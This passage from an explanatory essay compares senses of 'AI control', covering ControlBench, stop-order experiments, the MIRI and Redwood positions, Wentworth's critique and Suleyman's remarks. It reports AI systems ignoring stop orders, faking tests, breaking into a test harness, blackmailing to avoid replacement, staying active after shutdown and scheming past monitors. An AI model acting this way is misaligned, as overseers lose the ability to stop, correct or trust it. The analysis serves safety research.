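The first agent passes and the last one fails. The second did what the administrator ordered, but the judge might still label its behaviour harmful because it had already opened the list. The third would probably fail too, because attempting a forbidden action counts against the agent. From the operator's point of view, though, the third system worked, because the operator's program stopped the agent in time.

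The first agent's pass is the least informative about control, because the agent might refuse every harmful task in the benchmark but still ignore an order to stop a harmless job that was using too much memory. A model that refused all 900 tasks would have a failure rate of zero, even if nobody had ever seen it obey a stop order.

The rate also doesn't measure whether people could have stopped the agents from outside. The researchers gave each agent its prompt and let it run, and the paper doesn't describe anyone sending an order while an agent was working. But their software limited the length of every session, so they presumably could have ended any of them.

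GPT-5.2, running in OpenClaw, did something another model judged harmful on about 63% of tasks chosen to be difficult. Two kinds of added safeguard made little difference. This is a serious finding about the agents' safety, but it doesn't show that they disobeyed an operator 63% of the time or that nobody could have switched them off.

Other benchmarks with almost the same name use "control" in different senses. *Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering* (2024) describes an earlier ControlBench, which tests whether models can solve control engineering problems. A model could be very good at these and still ignore every stop order. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests how finely people can steer the behaviour of models and agents.

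### A stop order during harmless work

A better test of obedience uses a harmless task that an agent has no reason to refuse. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check a server's disk space, memory and load. After the agent's first or second command, a stop order appeared in the conversation or at the end of the command's output.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. None of the 20 agents mentioned the stop order afterwards when it was in the command output, while all 20 mentioned it when it was in the conversation but still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time on the same task.

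Munirathinam also tested a separate program that ends an agent's run as soon as the stop order appears. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while agents that only received the order stopped 23% of the time on the same task. The perfect score is unsurprising because the program doesn't need the agent's cooperation. The study is a single-author preprint with small samples and older models, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Still, unlike ControlBench, it distinguishes an agent that obeys a stop order from a system that somebody can stop whether or not the agent obeys.

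Another of Munirathinam's experiments shows why an operator has to decide whose orders come first. A server displayed a notice forbidding automated access. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs, but in only one of five when the operator told it that the owner had authorised the check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, withdrew in both of its runs even with the authorisation. Munirathinam thinks GPT-4o was arguably right to go ahead. Whether either agent counts as controllable depends on whether the server's notice or the operator's instruction has priority.

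### Why alignment may not be enough

Li and colleagues argue that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability is about whether people keep authority over it when the default is wrong or in dispute. They expect critics to reply that a better-aligned model would learn to defer to its overseers. They answer that operators most need a way to stop a system when its training has not worked as intended, and a safeguard that depends on successful training would not help them then.

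This argument is convincing even without ControlBench, which is poor evidence for it. A model with better values would refuse more of the harmful tasks and get a lower failure rate, even if nobody had gained any more authority over it. Carey and Everitt's result is better evidence, since it shows that an agent that usually knows when to shut down may still get in the way of a user who has changed their mind.

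Li and colleagues also respond to the objection that filters and monitors already give people enough control. They argue that these usually check one request or action at a time, so a blocked agent can look for another route. They say that in many of their failed runs the agent acknowledged a restriction and then carried on, though they don't give a count. The safeguards they tested relied largely on written instructions, so the results give reason to doubt that instructions are enough, but they aren't evidence about how well a control layer would work.

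They accept that such a layer might block useful work or interrupt people needlessly, and that somebody would have to decide who may override the agent. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting when an agent could do irreversible damage, but that operators can allow more freedom when little is at stake.

A control layer also has to be able to stop everything the agent has started. OpenAI shut down its research model in July 2026 and found another version still running several days later. The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues would help here, even for an operator with a reliable off switch. If the agents that an agent has built obey shutdown commands, the operator can tell them to stop; otherwise the operator has to find each one and stop it from outside.

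## Two opposite claims about whether AI can be controlled

An operator who can stop an agent from outside does not have to rely on how well its training went. The difference between stopping an agent and training it well explains most of an apparent disagreement between two groups of safety researchers. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* is a 2026 memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* claims that companies can control the first very useful AIs with "no fundamental research breakthroughs".

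The two claims can both be true, because MIRI means that developers cannot reliably shape a model's behaviour through training and instructions, while Redwood means that developers can limit the harm a model does, even if it is hostile.

### Shaping what a model does

A modern AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than from developers writing it by hand. MIRI argues that engineers who dislike the result can do little more than change something and see what happens.

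In 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could back them up. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. MIRI reports that Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said he had tinkered with the instructions without success and that the problem was in the underlying model. xAI later had to tell Grok not to look up what Musk or the company had said about controversial topics.

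MIRI gives many other examples. A few words can make any model released so far behave in ways its developer never intended, and users often find such words within hours of a release. A mechanic had been using ChatGPT for troubleshooting when it told him that he had brought it to life. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard coding problems, and one user reported that it would apologise and then cheat again in places harder to spot.

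The most alarming examples come from experiments by Lynch and colleagues. Models from every developer in the study sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Most were willing to take actions that would lead to someone's death, in what Lynch and colleagues call an "artificial setup". CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that Claude Opus 4's attempts to blackmail engineers also took place in fictional scenarios. These tests show what a model may do when a tester leaves it few alternatives, not how often it does so in ordinary use. Grok is better evidence for MIRI's claim because xAI was trying to make a product behave well and failed in public.

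In nearly all these cases, the developer wanted one behaviour and got another. Bostrom would file the problem under motivation selection, not capability control.

Some optimists use "control" in the same sense as MIRI and reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that developers choose all of a model's training data, decide the reward for each action, and can test the result in millions of situations, which no parent or government can do with people. Unlike Redwood's claim, theirs contradicts MIRI's. But developers can have many ways to influence a system without knowing which one will give the result they want. The image generators that could produce every level of colour saturation, but rarely the level requested, had the same problem.

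Recent evidence mostly favours MIRI here. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the proposed fixes is dependable yet.

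### Limiting what a hostile model can do

AI control, in Redwood's sense, starts from the possibility that all this training has failed. CSET describes the aim of AI control as getting useful work out of AI agents even when they try to misbehave.

The defining assumption is that the model may be scheming, which means that it hides its aims and works to defeat the safeguards around it. Redwood does not claim that any particular model is doing this, only that the safeguards should hold if it is. A company that takes security seriously does much the same with its staff. It can't be sure that no employee is working for a rival, so it tries to make sure that one who is can't do much damage. (The hostile aims need not arise by accident. CSET points out that somebody could put them there by tampering with the training data.)

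Redwood's standard is that a scheming AI should not cause a catastrophe before people catch it. Catching it counts as a success, even though it proves that alignment failed. A catastrophe from scheming requires two failures, one of alignment and one of control. If there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and a 10% chance that a scheming model would get past the safeguards, the chance of such a catastrophe is 2%.

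Redwood limits the claim to "early transformatively useful" AIs, the first that can substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, for instance by speeding up safety research. People and weaker, more trusted AIs oversee them. If the strongest AIs become too much more capable than their overseers, the safeguards will fail or become too burdensome, and eventually nobody will be able to tell whether the safeguards are good enough.

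Even for early systems, the claim is modest. Redwood says companies would need to make a substantial effort. It also says that if a company estimated from its tests that the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model was below 1%, the true figure would probably be more like 5% to 20%, because the tests could be wrong.

Redwood agrees with much of MIRI's case. It says no known technique can establish whether a capable model is scheming, because a schemer would behave well to seem aligned. MIRI in turn cites Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's agenda, who observed that current AIs regularly oversell their work and stop before finishing.

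One of MIRI's examples bears on both claims. OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking test, but a server that o1 was supposed to break into never started. The model looked around, found a flaw in the testing software, and broke into the program running the test. Neither its training nor the limits around it stopped o1 from cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got through much stronger limits.

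Neither incident refutes Redwood's claim, which is about what companies could achieve, not what they have achieved. But two of Redwood's reasons for optimism have weakened. Redwood argued that AIs could do little reasoning without writing it down, but GPT-6 Astra can solve fairly long maths problems without written working. Redwood also argued that a scheming AI would get little practice and might be unable to learn from its failures, but the agents in the July attack had a message board on which they could pass on what they had learned. Redwood expected that developers could impose some limits on unwritten reasoning and shared memory even if future AIs had more of both, so its claim can hold without these two assumptions, but it now depends more on companies imposing those limits.

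### How "AI control" changed its meaning

For years, the phrase "AI control" meant something close to what people now call alignment. Researchers at Redwood gave it its present meaning in December 2023, though CSET says they coined the term.

Christiano called his blog "AI control", following Bostrom's use of "control problem", and wrote *The state of the steering problem* for it. *The steering problem*, an earlier essay in the same line of work, refers to "the big-picture problem of AI control". The broad question behind it is how to make an AI do good things, which concerns an AI's behaviour in general, not the containment of a hostile one.

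*AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (Christiano, 2016) treated safety, control and value alignment as increasingly specific problems. Safety covered all the risks from AI. Control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and value alignment was the narrower task of building systems that share human preferences. Many people would now use "alignment" for both control and value alignment.

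The old and new senses of "control" set opposite standards. Arbital's *Scalable AI control* rejected "control techniques that will eventually break down" as AIs become more capable. Redwood accepts that its measures will break down but thinks they are still worth having. Taylor (2016) credited the argument about scaling to Christiano but wrote of techniques to "align" systems, already using the newer word for the old sense of "control".

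Christiano switched to "alignment" after an email discussion that Rob Bensinger of MIRI started. Several people disliked the term "control problem", and Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" as a synonym. He later explained that he meant only the second of Bostrom's two principal-agent problems, the one between a project and its AI.

That left the term "AI control" free for another use. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, already used it to mean keeping people able to control AI systems or restrict what they can do, and treated alignment as a separate technical problem. Redwood then also required the restrictions to work against an AI that tries to defeat them. It complained that earlier researchers who worried about scheming had mostly either worked on alignment or confused it with control.

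The new sense spread quickly. CSET reports that none of the research papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 were about control. By 2025, Google DeepMind was describing control as a second line of defence, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan was recommending government support for "AI control systems".

### From AI control to the control problem

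If AI control needs no new theory, it doesn't follow that the control problem needs none, though the history makes this easy to assume. The claim about AI control covers only deliberate subversion by early systems that people can still oversee. Bostrom's control problem is about a superintelligence, which could harm people without deceiving anyone.

Redwood's researchers themselves reject the conclusion. They expect nobody will be able to ensure the safety of wildly superintelligent AIs without alignment or some other method that goes beyond limiting an AI from outside, and they think companies should be very wary of building such AIs. "No new theory" also slightly overstates Redwood's claim, which is that no fundamental breakthrough is needed, though plenty of research remains.

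A better argument connects the two problems. If companies can get useful work out of controlled early AIs, those AIs could do the research that the control problem requires. A person or an AI would still have to make the breakthrough, and people would still have to recognise that it is right.

### Wentworth's case against control research

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people would recognise it. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025), he argues that scheming by early AIs accounts for only a small part of the risk of human extinction, so research on preventing it has little effect on the total risk. He doesn't deny that Redwood's measures could work.

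He imagines an early transformative AI of roughly human ability, followed by a superintelligence that will very probably kill or disempower people unless somebody has solved the alignment problem. The early AI's main job is to help solve that problem. In the disaster he considers most typical, it instead produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't safely test the answer, because the test would be to build a superintelligence, so it believes the answer and goes ahead.

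The early AI could mislead the safety team without scheming. It may flatter the team by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. If the team asks the AI to criticise its own plan, it may produce arguments that are convincing but mistaken. A researcher might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but the plan would still be wrong.

Wentworth also doubts that lessons from early systems will carry over to later ones. If an advanced AI's written reasoning were as long as the records of an entire society, no person could read it all, and some part would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole behaved well. Similarly, a charity can discuss reducing poverty at length while its work has quite different effects.

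Buck Shlegeris of Redwood replied that this was a reasonable account of the limits of AI control, but a poor argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research. He argued that early AIs that escape or sabotage research would make everything else harder, and might, for example, push companies into building a superintelligence they would not otherwise have built. He wrote that AI control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be".

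Shlegeris said that AI control also includes getting useful research out of scheming AIs, which brings it closer to Wentworth's concern. He wants people to work on getting useful research out of AIs that are *not* scheming too, but he considers that work outside the field. Wentworth's typical disaster is therefore outside AI control as Shlegeris defines it.

In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one reader put invented numbers into the two-stage model, assuming that a billion dollars would roughly halve the odds of disaster at one stage.

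| Extra spending | Risk from early AI | Risk from superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion on AI control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |

The reader concluded that both investments are well worth the money, contrary to Wentworth. But the gain from alignment, 0.9 percentage points, is 18 times the gain from control, which supports Wentworth's view that alignment matters more. This result depends heavily on the assumed 99% risk from superintelligence. If that risk were also 10%, and the same money cut it to 5%, the two investments would be equally good. The model also assumes that control does nothing for the second stage, which Shlegeris disputes.

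Another commenter suggested that companies would notice slop, because they would also test their AIs on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth answered that he expects the same AIs to make real breakthroughs where answers are easy to check and still produce slop in alignment, where answers are hard to check. When people can't check an answer properly, training rewards whatever appeals to their biases. Greenblatt's observation that current AIs often try to make sloppy work look good is some evidence for this.

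Other critics think that AI control could make things worse. Companies could use controlled AIs to build a superintelligence sooner, and preventing small disasters could hide the danger until a large one happens. One commenter said that a vast surveillance system that forces unwilling AIs to work could be a moral horror. A defender replied that the actual methods are objectionable only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. Shlegeris called it a general argument against anything that gives developers more options, but admitted that this does not make it wrong.

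About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that neither side had argued the central question. He expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth had also called 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AIs scheme *successfully*. Even the low end would justify a lot of work, whatever share of the total risk it represents. His argument is more convincing as a warning that success at AI control would leave most of the control problem unsolved.

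### Suleyman's claim that control comes first

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks control has to come before alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X on 7 January 2026, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). He worried that by talking so much about alignment, people were getting the order backwards.

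In Kalman's theory the sentence would be trivially true, because controllability means being able to steer a system to any state. Suleyman instead means capability control, which he calls containment. According to The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*, this means hard constraints on an AI system's capabilities and autonomy. In September 2026, he also raised runtime controllability when he worried about whether people could "turn it off, or interrupt it, or control it", as quoted in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*.

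He has also used "containment" more broadly. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), the term appears alongside a proposal that governments license powerful AI. His definition at the time covered the ability to monitor, restrict and even close down whole technologies. This is closer to the "global" control problem, which concerns everyone's AIs, than to limits on one company's model.

The January claim is false if taken literally, because an AI with the right aims would do what people wanted even if nobody could restrain it. But the claim is sensible as advice, because developers can't yet tell whether alignment has worked and so should have limits in place before they rely on it. Redwood gives much the same reason for AI control, but treats control as a second line of defence to build alongside alignment.

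Suleyman also applies the claim to much stronger systems than Redwood does. In an essay, he says Microsoft wants a superintelligence that is "contained, value-aligned" and focused on human well-being. He told Reuters that everyone in the industry has the same aim, "to try to control a superintelligence", according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* (2026). Redwood's argument covers only early systems, so it doesn't support applying the claim to superintelligence.

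In the same interview, he criticised Anthropic for teaching Claude that it might deserve welfare, because this would make Claude harder to turn off. He may be right, but his objection is about Claude's disposition to accept shutdown, which is part of corrigibility. If training can make an AI harder to contain, containment partly depends on alignment and cannot simply come before it.

### Attempts to fix the vocabulary

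A proposal on the forum LessWrong would separate the "control problem" from the "alignment problem" altogether. It defines alignment as shaping an AI's policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. Control covers methods that leave the policy alone, such as monitoring, limits on capability and a kill switch, and that keep people able to contain the AI and recover from any damage. An AI can then have either property without the other:

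| | The AI has the aims people intended | The AI has other aims |
|---|---|---|
| People have control | It helps people fit it with a kill switch | People hold it back with a monitor and a kill switch |
| People have lost control | It helps people, but nobody can stop it | It pursues its own aims, and nobody can stop it |

This differs from Bostrom, whose control problem includes shaping the AI's aims. An AI in the lower left cell would count as solving his problem, even though the proposal calls it a loss of control. The LessWrong author expects control tools to be useless against a superintelligence, so people may have to accept that cell as the best available outcome.

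The proposal's "control" is nearly the same as capability control, but it is looser than Redwood's. A kill switch that a clever AI could disable counts as a control tool by the proposal's definition but not by Redwood's. The proposal also confusingly describes control as a way of ensuring that an AI is aligned, although a kill switch can stop a misaligned AI without making it more aligned.

The textbook material in *Definitions*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, similarly distinguishes alignment, which prevents an AI's preferences from diverging from people's, from control, which deals with the consequences if they diverge anyway. This fits Redwood's use of "control" fairly well, provided readers don't take it to mean that developers can wait for signs of trouble before adding safeguards.

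*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "control" for both activities but specifies whether people are trying to control an AI's motivations or the options open to it. These correspond closely to Bostrom's motivation selection and capability control. Specifying this is easy, and it would have prevented most of the confusion between MIRI's claim, which is about motivations, and Redwood's, which is about options.

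Even "control over the options" doesn't specify whom the limits protect. *Subtypes of Control in AI Alignment* therefore divides control by who suffers the harm and whether anyone intended it. In the first subtype, an AI can't do anything unacceptably bad to its own user, even if it tries to. This rules out emptying the user's bank account, but it may not protect other people, since the AI could still obediently help its user empty a stranger's account.
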